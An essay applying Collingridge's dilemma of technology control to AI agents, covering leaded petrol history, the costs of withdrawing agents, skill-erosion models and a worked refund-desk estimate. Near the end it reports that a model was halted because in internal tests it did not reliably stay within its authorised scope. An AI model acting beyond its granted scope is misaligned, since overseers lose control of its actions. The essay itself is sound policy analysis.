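# The Collingridge dilemma and AI agents: how early to act on adoption, and how to keep agents removable

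## The Collingridge dilemma and why agent adoption raises it

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in the governance of technology. While a technology is new, people can change or stop it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify trying. Once the harms are clear, the technology has spread, and changing it is expensive and slow. David Collingridge, who worked in the Technology Policy Unit of the University of Aston in Birmingham, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on technology policy often cite him but read him superficially, and that most discuss the dilemma without his remedy.

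An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a company's software. A chatbot can draft a reply to a supplier, but a person still has to send it and pay the bill. An agent can read the invoice, check it against the order and make the payment. Firms can therefore hand over whole pieces of work. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that efficiency gains rise with the scope of what people delegate, which gives firms a reason to keep handing over more.

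A cautious government might leave agents alone for now and restrict them later if wide use shows that the risks are real. This plan needs an adoption signal, which measures how widely or deeply people use agents, such as the share of firms that run them or the share of work that agents do. It also needs a trigger, which is a value of that signal, set in advance, at which a stated response begins. The response could range from narrower permissions to full withdrawal, where people or other software take over the agents' work. But while the signal rises towards the trigger, firms, suppliers and staff rearrange their work around the agents. This process ends in entrenchment, the state in which so much has formed around a technology that changing or removing it is slow and expensive.

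### A shortage of knowledge, then a shortage of power

Collingridge started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's unwanted effects, which Croy (1996) quotes from Collingridge's book in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Somebody must know that the technology is causing or will cause harm, and people must be able to change the technology to prevent it. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early in a technology's life, people know too little, in Collingridge's words, "to warrant controlling its development". Later they know enough, but control "has become costly and slow".

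Early on, people lack information, which research could in principle provide. Later, the problem is a lack of power, because even if everyone agrees about what has gone wrong, they may be unable to change it without sacrifices they are unwilling to make.

Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 designers and lawmakers could easily have changed it, but nobody could have forecast the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. By 1980 the effects were well known, but the car had become very hard to change. Croy notes that Collingridge never put the argument in the strict form of a dilemma, and reconstructs it as one. In Croy's version, controlling a technology by early prediction fails because the predictions are unreliable, and controlling it by reacting to events fails because by then the technology is too hard to change.

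Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to escape the dilemma by improving predictions, as most people who want to escape it do. Bayesian decision theory requires the decision-maker to list the possible outcomes, assign each a probability, and choose the action with the best expected result. Collingridge held that nobody can list the possible outcomes of a new technology. He called this deciding under ignorance, as opposed to deciding under risk, and he followed the philosopher Karl Popper in assuming that errors are certain and planning for them.

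### Lead in petrol

Collingridge's unit at Aston studied one of the car's effects, lead pollution, in detail. His doctoral student John McEvoy examined how Britain might remove lead from petrol and what each method would cost. *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (McEvoy, 1979) is a good account of the problem by someone working on it before anyone knew the outcome.

Refiners added lead compounds to petrol to stop engines knocking and make them run more smoothly and efficiently. General Motors researchers first tried lead in 1921. According to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*, they knew of other additives but believed lead would be more profitable.

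Experts knew more about the dangers of leaded petrol early on than a simple version of the dilemma suggests. The BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* describes a US government conference on the subject in Washington in May 1925. A vice-president of the Ethyl Corporation called leaded petrol a "gift of God", and Alice Hamilton, the country's foremost authority on lead, replied that where there is lead, cases of poisoning sooner or later follow. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist quoted in the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, expected conditions to "grow worse so gradually" that the poisoning would creep in. Hamilton and Henderson were right, but manufacture went ahead because they lacked evidence strong enough to overrule people who wanted the benefits. Having warnings without decisive evidence is much more common than total ignorance,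 and it is the current situation with agents.

The standard for proving harm was then set too high. Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, concluded from research on lead workers that harm begins only above 80 micrograms of lead per 100 millilitres of blood. McEvoy reports that city dwellers in Britain had 10 to 25, so by Kehoe's figure no action was needed. But Kehoe had studied poisoning that a doctor could see. Evidence of subtler damage came decades later, and opponents could contest nearly all of it. Sutton, in a history of the campaign against leaded petrol, describes how Herbert Needleman collected thousands of children's milk teeth and found up to five times more lead in children from districts with heavy traffic than in suburban children. The more exposed children also had average IQ scores four points lower. His results began to appear in 1979, and the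 Lead Industries Association asked Congress to drop or delay its planned legislation.

By then lead was hard to remove. Antiknock agents took about a fifth of the lead that the United States consumed in 1968 (261,897 of 1,328,790 tons). McEvoy treats refineries and engines as one system because a change to the fuel affects both. Probe International's *The Leaded Gasoline Case Study* (2011) gives an example of what control costs in practice: European governments taxed leaded petrol more heavily and committed the revenue to refinery upgrades and engine modifications. American regulation began in 1973, and lead was essentially gone from petrol there by 1992. Algeria was the last country to ban it, in 2021, according to Our World in Data.

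According to EBSCO's summary, the Environmental Protection Agency issued the first of the American rules in January 1973, on the finding that leaded petrol compromised the emission-control equipment that new cars now had to carry. A rule about lead emissions themselves followed only in December. The chance to regulate therefore came from a conflict between leaded petrol and another required technology, which planners can't count on.

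McEvoy's own problem was what to do about lead in 1979, in what he called a state of gross ignorance. Removing lead at street level would waste a great deal of money if it was harmless, but if it was harmful and Britain waited for proof, the damage to children might be irreversible. He could estimate the costs fairly well but could not value the benefits at all, so he could not use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Instead, he ranked the options by their cost per microgram of lead removed from the blood, and described the expense as an insurance premium. A government would then know the premium before deciding whether to pay it.

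### The remedy: choose what is easy to correct

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) makes this point when applying the dilemma to AI regulation. He reasoned that if nobody can forecast a technology's effects, people should prefer options they could tolerate being wrong about. He defined a few terms for comparing options in this way. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

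| Term | Meaning | Example with an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control cost | The cost of applying a remedy to a decision that proves mistaken | The firm pays to rehire clerks and rebuild the old process |
| Corrigibility | How easily people can correct a decision: they find the mistake quickly and cheaply, and its effects cost little to remove | Staff spot a wrong payment the same day and recall it |
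| Controllability | How effectively, cheaply and promptly society can redirect the technology as a whole, beyond fixing single errors | A regulator can narrow the payment rights of all such agents within weeks |
| Flexibility | How far a decision keeps other options open | The firm keeps a second supplier and clerks who can still do the job |
| Insensitivity to error | How little a wrong choice changes the final pay-off, given quick discovery and remedy | Picking the worse of two agents leaves the firm about as well off |

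AI safety researchers use "corrigibility" to mean whether an AI system accepts correction from the people who run it. Collingridge applies the word to decisions about a technology. If a firm can pay its suppliers only through an agent, its decision to adopt that agent is barely corrigible, even if the agent obeys every instruction to stop.

Collingridge seems to use "control cost" in two senses. Genus and Stirling take the definition in the table from page 33 of the 1980 book, and by that definition a good option has a low control cost. But in a passage on page 38, which Croy quotes, Collingridge says people pay for corrigibility with *high* control costs. There he seems to mean the cost of staying flexible, which people pay in advance whether or not anything goes wrong. A planner has to keep the two costs separate, because spending more in advance lowers the later cost.

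People should monitor a decision for as long as it stands, checking its real consequences for errors. Where they cannot tell what a correction would cost, they should favour options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less. Many small units leave more room for manoeuvre than a few large ones. People should also watch for what Collingridge, describing energy planning, called the hedging circle. Planners expand supply in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the growth in demand then appears to confirm the forecast. A firm that buys agent capacity before it needs it and then finds work to fill it will produce a rising adoption signal in much the same way.

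Collingridge identified four obstacles to correction, and all of them have a counterpart among agents.

Developed technologies become entrenched because they are interdependent, so changing one means changing many others. *Humans Coexist, So Must Embodied Artificial Agents* (2025) describes a version of this for agents with physical bodies. When a fixed, generic agent is placed among people, the people adapt to it until their workflows converge on the ones that suit the agent. The paper calls this "steamrolling". Its evidence is an estimate that 35% of computer science abstracts now have the style of a language model, but that estimate concerns writing habits and provides little evidence of how hard an agent would be to remove.

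Competition narrows the options, because rivals compete to do the same thing better and stop looking at alternatives. A firm that keeps trained clerks in reserve pays for them when its competitor does not, so firms tend to cut this fallback first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a worse case, in which developers find a safety risk and release the system anyway under competitive pressure. The dilemma doesn't cover this case, because the developers have both the knowledge and the power to act but don't use them.

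Dogmatism is the tendency of experts with a stake in a technology to shield it from criticism. Collingridge discussed how a few authorities can dominate a research field, which is known as the "Kehoe problem" after Kehoe's lead threshold of 80 micrograms. Anyone who designs a trigger for agents should take this problem seriously, because a trigger is also a number below which people feel entitled to do nothing. If the people who supply the evidence also gain from delay, the number can be wrong for decades.

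Large projects have long lead times, big units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure. These features bring economies of scale when the project goes well, but they make a mistaken decision slow and expensive to correct. Agents are a mixed case because a firm can start using one in an afternoon, but thousands of firms may rely on the same underlying model, so correcting that model would affect all of them at once.

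### How the argument runs for agents

Applied to a plan that waits for usage data, the dilemma unfolds like this:

1. Officials suspect that agents could do harm at scale. They have warnings and little proof, so they leave agents alone and watch an adoption signal.
2. Use grows, and evidence grows with it. More agents meet more situations that no tester thought of, and incidents accumulate.
3. The same use creates dependence. Firms reassign the staff who did the work, let the old software lapse and accept deadlines that only agents can meet.
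4. The signal reaches the trigger. Officials check the figure, decide what to do and give firms time to comply. Detection, decision and implementation together make up the response time, and adoption goes on rising throughout it.
5. The restriction takes effect at a higher level of adoption than the trigger named, and the cost is that of the higher level.

The adoption figure that officials use to justify acting is therefore also a rough measure of how disruptive acting will be. This argument has three premises, which are not equally important: use reveals risk, dependence grows with use, and a response takes time. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions similar assumptions about timing, knowledge and power in the original dilemma.

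The Collingridge dilemma assumes that use reveals a technology's risks, which is truer of some agent risks than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of regulation and finds that new technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms, such as known pollutants, which regulators can address without waiting to see what happens. Some agent risks are like that. Every security team already understands the damage done when an agent deletes a customer database or leaks a password, so nobody needs adoption data to justify a rule about it. But the article counts AI among the weakly defined technologies, whose risks depend heavily on how people use and adapt to them and for which both knowledge and control are poor. Harm from large numbers of agents dealing with one another is probably a risk of this second kind.

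The premise can also fail the other way. A harm as gradual as the one Henderson feared may not show up in use for a long time, and a count of firms running agents measures exposure, not damage. Waiting then increases dependence but adds very little knowledge, so it no longer serves its purpose, and the dilemma is no easier.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) offers a model of how dependence grows with use. It adapts the economist Brian Arthur's account of lock-in, in which the return to each adopter rises steadily with the number of adopters. In the new version, the quality of what the system produces also varies with adoption. Quality may rise at first, but past a threshold it falls, because errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the output. Each person still has reason to adopt, since delegating saves effort, even as the result for everyone gets worse. This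 is a model and not a measurement, but if it is roughly right, growing adoption also undermines Collingridge's remedy, because monitoring depends on people who can recognise a mistake.

If firms kept people in practice and a working alternative at hand, their dependence on agents would not grow, and a late restriction would be little more disruptive than an early one. Officials could then wait for good evidence, and the only drawback would be the harm done in the meantime. Collingridge's remedy is an attempt to keep dependence from growing.

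The premise about response time matters less than it seems to, because a faster response would shrink the problem but not remove it. If officials could act the moment the signal reached the trigger, they would avoid the extra dependence that builds up during the response, but firms would still lose everything that already depended on agents at the trigger level. The dilemma would disappear only if people could establish the risk without wide use, or keep dependence from growing as use spreads.

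### Objections

Ron Johnston in 1984 and Asle Kiran in 2012 both read Collingridge as separating technology from society too sharply, as though a finished device arrived from outside and society then had to cope with it. Collingridge replied in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well", which Genus and Stirling, who report the exchange, find somewhat defensive. Kiran's more useful objection is that the dilemma offers only an early moment and a late one, while people settle what a technology is for, and how it works, in the long period between. This seems correct for agents, and it helps the planner, because adoption is gradual and has many points at which a firm chooses whether to keep its clerks or a regulator chooses what to require. Control gets harder over that period, and a trigger is an attempt to choose when to act within it.

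*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) objects that the dilemma names a timing problem without explaining why the knowledge is missing. The objection fits Collingridge's famous sentence better than his book, which does explain this by giving reasons why expert bias goes unnoticed: the Kehoe problem, unequal funding for the experts on different sides, and official secrecy.

Croy makes a more basic criticism. Flexibility costs money, and nobody can put all their resources into detecting and correcting errors, so a developer must decide how much flexibility to buy. That decision requires an estimate of how frequent and severe the errors will be, which is the kind of forecast Collingridge declared impossible. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, because neither the idea nor the instruments existed. The errors may also turn out to be trivial, and when a problem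 is pressing, a slower approach that is easier to correct can be the worse choice.

Croy denies that ignorance is ever so complete. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could predict its consequences far better than anyone could have predicted those of the car in 1908. Most technologies fall between these two cases, and their consequences can be predicted with some reliability. For these, he recommends developing several options at once and making sure that some are easy to correct. This weakens Collingridge's rule but makes it usable. Agents are closer to the electric car, because firms know what it costs to replace a supplier or retrain a clerk and can at least roughly estimate the cost of reversing adoption. Croy also compared educational software that made teaching decisions itself with software that advised a teacher. He judged the advisory kind easier to correct because a versatile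 human kept most of the control, though he allowed that this would change if computers came to rival human judgement. Agents are designed to make decisions themselves, so they resemble the less correctable kind, and even if their judgement improved, a firm would still lack the staff who used to do the work.

Collingridge's scheme is weakest on who decides. Genus and Stirling point out that he never says how to identify the people whom a technology affects, or how to give them real influence against powerful interests. This gap matters for a trigger because the firms that would pay for a withdrawal know who they are and can argue for a high threshold, while the people whom agents might harm may not know it yet. Collingridge came closest to an answer in 1992, when he wrote that learning by trial and error needs interest groups that share power, "each having a veto". Vetoes would protect people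 who otherwise have no voice in the decision, but they would also lengthen the response time, and adoption would keep rising while the groups negotiated.

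## Estimating what it would cost to withdraw agents

Planners need to express how entrenched agents are in money and weeks, and they can use Collingridge's control cost to do so. A firm that withdraws its agents pays once to set up another way of working, which includes hiring and training people, reconnecting software and ending contracts. It also loses whatever work goes undone until the replacement runs at full speed. After that, the firm may keep paying more each week than it paid for agents. This extra weekly cost should be listed separately, because it would arise even if the changeover took a single night.

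Five kinds of dependence raise these figures. Firms redesign work around agents, tie themselves to one supplier, and connect other software to the agents' output. Staff lose the skill to do the work themselves, and people whose revenue or politics depend on agents resist any restriction.

### Wide use and deep use

Most adoption signals measure how widely agents are used by counting users, such as firms with at least one agent or staff with a licence. How hard agents would be to withdraw depends much more on depth, meaning how much of a piece of work would stop without them. Suppose 2,000 people in a company let an agent book their meetings, while three people oversee another agent that pays all the company's suppliers. The company could lose the meeting agent tonight with little disruption, but if it lost the payment agent, its suppliers would go unpaid.

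An average also doesn't show how heavily each person relies on AI. Fortune (2026) cites a study in the journal *Science* which found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions from the United States on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Every programmer could be using AI for a bit less than a third of their work, or a bit less than a third of programmers could be using it for all of theirs. The total would be the same, but programmers who use AI for everything would find withdrawal far harder. A spokesperson for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put the share of the company's code written by AI at between 70% and 90% in the same month.

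Some published figures come closer to measuring how deeply people depend on agents. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses of Claude through its programming interface were automation, in which the user hands over the task, compared with about 50% on the Claude.ai website. A later Anthropic analysis found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. That is half a working week, but these users might still be able to do the job alone. For each important process, a planner should ask how much of the work would still get done a week after the agents were switched off.

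### Work redesigned around agents

For work that a firm has redesigned around agents, the number to collect is the ratio of incoming work to what the present staff could do by hand. A ratio near one means the firm has kept its capacity to do the work without agents. At a ratio of four, three-quarters of the work stops on the day the agents are withdrawn, however skilled the staff are.

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures about its own dependence on Claude. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines that reach production and that Anthropic's records can attribute to Claude. Anthropic thinks it is an underestimate, because the records have gaps and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated.

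Engineers at the company now mostly direct and review what Claude writes, and one employee had written no code for about five months. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude also automatically reviews proposed changes before they are merged, and human review has become a bottleneck. Withdrawing Claude would therefore remove the main author of the code and one of its reviewers at the same time, and leave the engineers to maintain a codebase that had grown much faster than they could have written it.

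Anthropic measures AI involvement in its research on a scale that the research group Epoch AI developed, from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, "collaborates", or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform. If Anthropic withdrew its agents, people would have to take over nearly all of each task that Claude had been leading. Most of the remaining work, which people already direct closely, would slow down a great deal but probably not stop.

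All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product they describe. They also measure activity, and Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Its March 2026 poll of 130 research staff is a better starting point for estimating a control cost. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Anthropic's best model as they would have with no AI. If that is accurate, withdrawal would cut these teams' output by three-quarters. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, but even if it was only twofold, withdrawal would halve output. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, recommends that the company improve its staff surveys with a bigger sample, different framing and finer response options.

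Losing some of the agents' output would do little harm because nobody had been waiting for it. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic cites the fixes as work that would not otherwise have happened. The fixes would stay in place if agents were withdrawn. So an estimate should separate the work a firm did before it had agents, and must go on doing, from the work that became worthwhile only because agents were cheap.

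### Suppliers and connected software

Dependence on one supplier matters when a restriction applies to a single company or model, because the firm could respond by switching, but a second supplier doesn't help if the restriction covers all agents. A firm should measure how much of its agent work its largest supplier handles and how long switching would take. It can estimate the time by giving a rival agent a sample of real tasks and counting the hours the firm's engineers need before the results pass the usual checks. A firm is highly dependent when one supplier runs an essential process and switching would take months of rewriting instructions, permissions and tests.

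Coding agent use on public GitHub is heavily concentrated in a few tools. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) traces 136.1 million code changes to particular agents, 77% of them to Claude Code and 91% to the top three tools. These shares are only a rough guide to use, because what counts as a change differs between tools (Replit Agent, for example, saves one at every prompt).

A company with a large market share may still be easy for customers to leave. Stanford HAI (2026) found that the best models from four companies were within 25 points of one another in March 2026, on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Anthropic's had 1,503 points and OpenAI's had 1,481. By the usual rating formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53 times in 100. These votes are weak evidence about long tasks with tools, but they suggest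 that there were close substitutes. If so, most of the cost of switching comes from what a firm has built around the model.

Billing records could show how often firms switch models. Willison (2026) describes the Ramp AI Index, which estimates adoption from the spending of 70,000 companies that use Ramp's credit cards. The data can even distinguish between versions of one supplier's models. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026, and Opus 5, which came out only on 24 July, accounted for 3.5%. Anyone who followed the same companies from month to month could calculate a switching rate. The records would not show the full cost of switching, because a model supplier's invoice leaves out the customer's own engineering time. A low switching rate would also be ambiguous, since firms may stay because leaving is expensive or because they are content.

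Other software that relies on an agent's output is easy to overlook. The firm should list every system that reads what the agent writes, and check whether a person could supply the same input and how fast. The worst case is a chain of systems that has no screen for manual entry, or that needs more entries per hour than people could type. Anthropic's agents can hand hours of work to other agents, so removing one can stall several others.

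Shared infrastructure also adapts to agents. According to Anthropic, GitHub received about a billion code commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, and it has been rushing to add capacity. If agents were widely withdrawn, much of that capacity could sit idle, and no single customer's estimate would include that loss.

### Revenue and political resistance

Resistance raises control cost mainly by delaying action, as the lead industry tried to do in Congress. A planner should find out how much revenue a restriction would remove and how many companies earn it, because a few companies with large losses can organise more easily than thousands with small ones. It also matters whether the officials who would have to act have already committed themselves to not acting.

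By that last measure, resistance in the United States is high. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown of AI. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

Competition gives even sympathetic companies a reason to resist restrictions. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but argues that a pause by one laboratory alone would mostly change which developer is ahead. A restriction on a single company will immediately face the same objection.

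When a customer stops paying for an agent, the supplier loses the fee and the customer saves it. A planner who adds all of the supplier's lost revenue to the customers' losses, without subtracting that saving, overestimates the cost of withdrawal. The supplier's revenue is still a useful measure of how strongly it will oppose withdrawal.

### Lost skill

A firm can solve most of the problems above with money and advance notice. Lost skill is harder to recover, because people have to practise, and they do the job badly while they practise. To measure how much skill remains, a firm can have a sample of staff do the task without AI and record their speed and errors. It also needs to know how long someone out of practice takes to get back to standard. Withdrawing agents from a team is risky if few of its members meet the standard without AI and relearning takes longer than the firm can wait.

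Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models mathematically what this does to a whole population. The paper concerns AI assistance in general. Each person works either unaided or with AI, and has a skill *s* between 0 and 1, the quality of the work they could do alone. Unaided work is worth *s*. AI-assisted work is worth *b* − *cx*, where *b* is the benefit of AI, *x* is the share of people who use it, and *c* reflects how much value AI-assisted work loses as everyone's results become more alike. The main results set *c* to zero, so AI-assisted work is worth *b*. If *b* is 1, it is worth as much as an expert's work.

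Skill depends on practice, at a relearning rate *L* and an erosion rate *E*:

- While a person works unaided, d*s*/d*t* = *L*(1 − *s*), so skill climbs towards 1.
- While a person relies on AI, d*s*/d*t* = −*Es*, so skill decays towards 0.

At rate *R*, each person looks at someone chosen at random and may copy that person's way of working. They are more likely to copy the more that person earns relative to them. They consider what the other person earns today, not what they would earn themselves after switching. Someone who has relied on AI for years and copies a skilled colleague who works without it will earn only what their own weakened skills can earn.

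Suppose everyone starts as an expert. A person who tries AI earns *b* while everyone else earns 1, so AI spreads only if *b* is above 1. Now suppose everyone relies on AI and has no skill left. If skill didn't erode, people would return to unaided work as soon as *b* fell below 1. With erosion, a person who gives up AI (a "holdout," in Lambiotte's term) earns almost nothing at first, becomes worth copying only as skill comes back, and may return to AI at any time. The population returns to unaided work only if each holdout converts, on average, more than one AI user before going back to AI. Lambiotte proves that this happens exactly when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time spent holding out, exceeds *b*.

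The holdouts' average skill is easy to calculate if pay has very little influence on whom people copy. Holdouts then go back to AI at rate *R*/2, so they hold out for 2/*R* on average, and after a time *t* their skill is 1 − e^(−*Lt*). Averaging over the time they hold out gives *L*/(*L* + *R*/2), which equals ρ/(1 + ρ) with ρ = 2*L*/*R*. The ratio ρ is how long people stick with a way of working, divided by how long skill takes to rebuild.

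With ρ = 0.4, the formula gives a return threshold of 0.29. The threshold is 0.32 in Lambiotte's simulated case, where pay matters more, so the least skilled holdouts give up soonest and the average skill of the rest is higher. When *b* is between 0.32 and 1, a population stays as it is, whether it consists of experts or relies on AI. People would drift back on their own only if AI-assisted work became worth less than a third of an expert's work. A tax on AI use works by lowering *b*, so it would have to be very large.

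This threshold does not depend on the erosion rate *E*, because once everyone has relied on AI for long enough, skill is close to zero however quickly it eroded. It depends on how much skill people who stop using AI can rebuild before they give up. In Lambiotte's illustration, people reconsider their use of AI about once a week and skill adapts over about five weeks. Someone who stops using AI then holds out for roughly two weeks, which is too short to recover most of the lost skill. Doubling the relearning rate raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, so people return to working without AI while it is still worth considerably more.

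Faster erosion makes it easier to fall into dependence. With *b* at 0.6, and once skills have settled, the tipping point is at 71% adoption if skill erodes half as fast as people relearn it, and at 48% if it erodes twice as fast. A period of low prices can also do lasting damage. Lambiotte temporarily raised *b* from 0.6 to 1.2 in a version of the model where people occasionally change their way of working at random. Every simulated population recovered after 15 time units at the higher value, but none did after 17. If people reconsider how they work every week, the critical period is about four months.

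Adoption and average skill are poor predictors of whether a population ends up using AI. Lambiotte started several populations at 70% adoption and an average skill of 0.6, but some ended with everybody using AI and others with nobody using it. The outcome depended on who had the skill. A unit of skill in someone who still worked unaided affected the outcome about three times as much as a unit in an AI user, whose skill kept eroding. So a firm that tests its staff should report results for AI users and unaided workers separately.

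Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data, and it assumes identical people who can all observe one another. The thresholds also shift with the assumptions. If people choose a way of working at random on 2% of the occasions when they reconsider, the range in which both states are stable shrinks from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82. The 0.32 threshold therefore should not be written into a regulation. The model is more useful for showing that planners should find out how fast people relearn, as firms rarely record this.

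People in Lambiotte's model return to working without agents voluntarily, whereas a withdrawal forces everyone back at once. The skill equation also gives the work lost in a forced return, which is (1 − *s*₀)/*L* of an expert's working time over the whole recovery for someone who restarts with skill *s*₀. If the adaptation time is five weeks, a person with no skill left loses five weeks of work, and a person who kept 40% of their skill loses three.

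In that calculation, a population that has lost everything relearns as quickly as one with plenty of experts to learn from. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, assumes instead that rebuilding needs mentors and established routines, so it slows down as they disappear. Below a certain threshold, capacity keeps falling even after the AI has gone, unless somebody deliberately rebuilds it through apprenticeships or protected practice. This is also a model, and with Battu's illustrative values the threshold once all AI has gone is about 5% of full capacity, so nearly all capacity must be lost before it stops recovering on its own. A firm that has dismissed its whole team and kept no records might be below that threshold.

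Measurements of skill loss come mostly from narrow tasks, and the best-known recent ones concern colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

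The study was observational, so it does not establish that the software caused the drop of a fifth in three months. The patients, the season or some other trend could have changed between the two periods. Doctors may also have found less because they were busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived.

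*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a withdrawal. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards, with no significant change. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from the starting share once the researchers had adjusted for other factors.

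Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the trainees were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

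We can't learn much from either study about people who stop doing a job altogether, because all of these doctors kept performing colonoscopies, with software that pointed things out to them. A clerk whose work an agent has taken over gets no practice at all, so the Norwegian result is probably too reassuring when applied to agents.

### A worked estimate for a refund desk

An invented online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a week. Agents settle 9,000 of them, and five clerks deal with the other 1,000. An experienced clerk can handle 200 a week, so without agents the shop would need 50 clerks, 45 more than it has. Fifteen former refund clerks still work elsewhere in the company and could come back. The other 30 would have to come from outside the company.

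Three systems take the agents' decisions directly: the payment system, the stock records and the fraud checks. Engineers need four weeks to give clerks a way into them, and the returning clerks can't start until then. New clerks arrive after eight weeks. Suppose that returners have kept 40% of their skill, that new clerks start with none, and that both learn at the five-week rate from Lambiotte's illustration. The lost work, in weeks of an experienced clerk's time, is then:

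- 60 weeks while 15 returners wait for the systems
- 45 weeks while the returners get back up to speed
- 240 weeks while 30 posts stand empty
- 150 weeks while the new clerks learn

The total is 495 clerk-weeks, or 99,000 late refunds. The desk handles a tenth of its normal volume for the first four weeks and doesn't get back to 90% until week 18. The shop pays an outside contractor to clear the backlog, and some customers dispute the original payment with their bank while they wait.

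| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, including replacements for the 15 who return | 45 people at £3,000 | £135,000 |
| Training | 45 clerks at £1,000 | £45,000 |
| Reconnecting systems | 6 engineers for 4 weeks at £2,000 a week | £48,000 |
| Contractor to clear late refunds | 99,000 at £6 | £594,000 |
| Disputed payments | 5% of 99,000, at £15 each | £74,250 |
| Total control cost | | £896,250 |

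Once the desk is fully staffed, the shop also pays £27,000 more for every week that the restriction lasts. The 45 extra staff cost £31,500 a week, at £700 each, compared with £4,500 for the agents.

About three-quarters of the control cost comes from late refunds. The software work, which a technical team would probably think of first, makes up 5%. The estimate is therefore most sensitive to time. Each extra week of recruitment adds £40,500. If clerks take ten weeks to learn instead of the five assumed here, and work at the same rate while learning, the cost rises by £263,250. A survey that counts firms with agents would count this shop the same as one whose only agent books meetings.

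The estimate also assumes that no other shop is withdrawing its agents. If a regulator withdrew refund agents everywhere, thousands of shops would be trying to hire the same clerks in the same month, and recruitment would probably take longer than eight weeks. The contractor might have no staff to spare, or might have been using agents itself. Adding up firms' separate estimates would therefore understate the cost of a general withdrawal, probably by a wide margin.

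## What recent restrictions on deployed AI models cost and how long they took

If Collingridge was right, restricting a technology should become slower and more expensive as people come to rely on it. Events in 2026 allow a rough check of this. Between February and November, AI companies and the US government delayed, suspended or removed several models, ranging from one Anthropic had not begun training to one the US military was using in a war.

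### Models held back before release

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report that month, added that OpenAI had planned a public release for October and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Because the model had never been released to the public, customers had no work to move off it, and OpenAI owed nobody notice or a refund. The company gave up whatever revenue and lead over rivals an October release would have brought, but the value of these is unknown.

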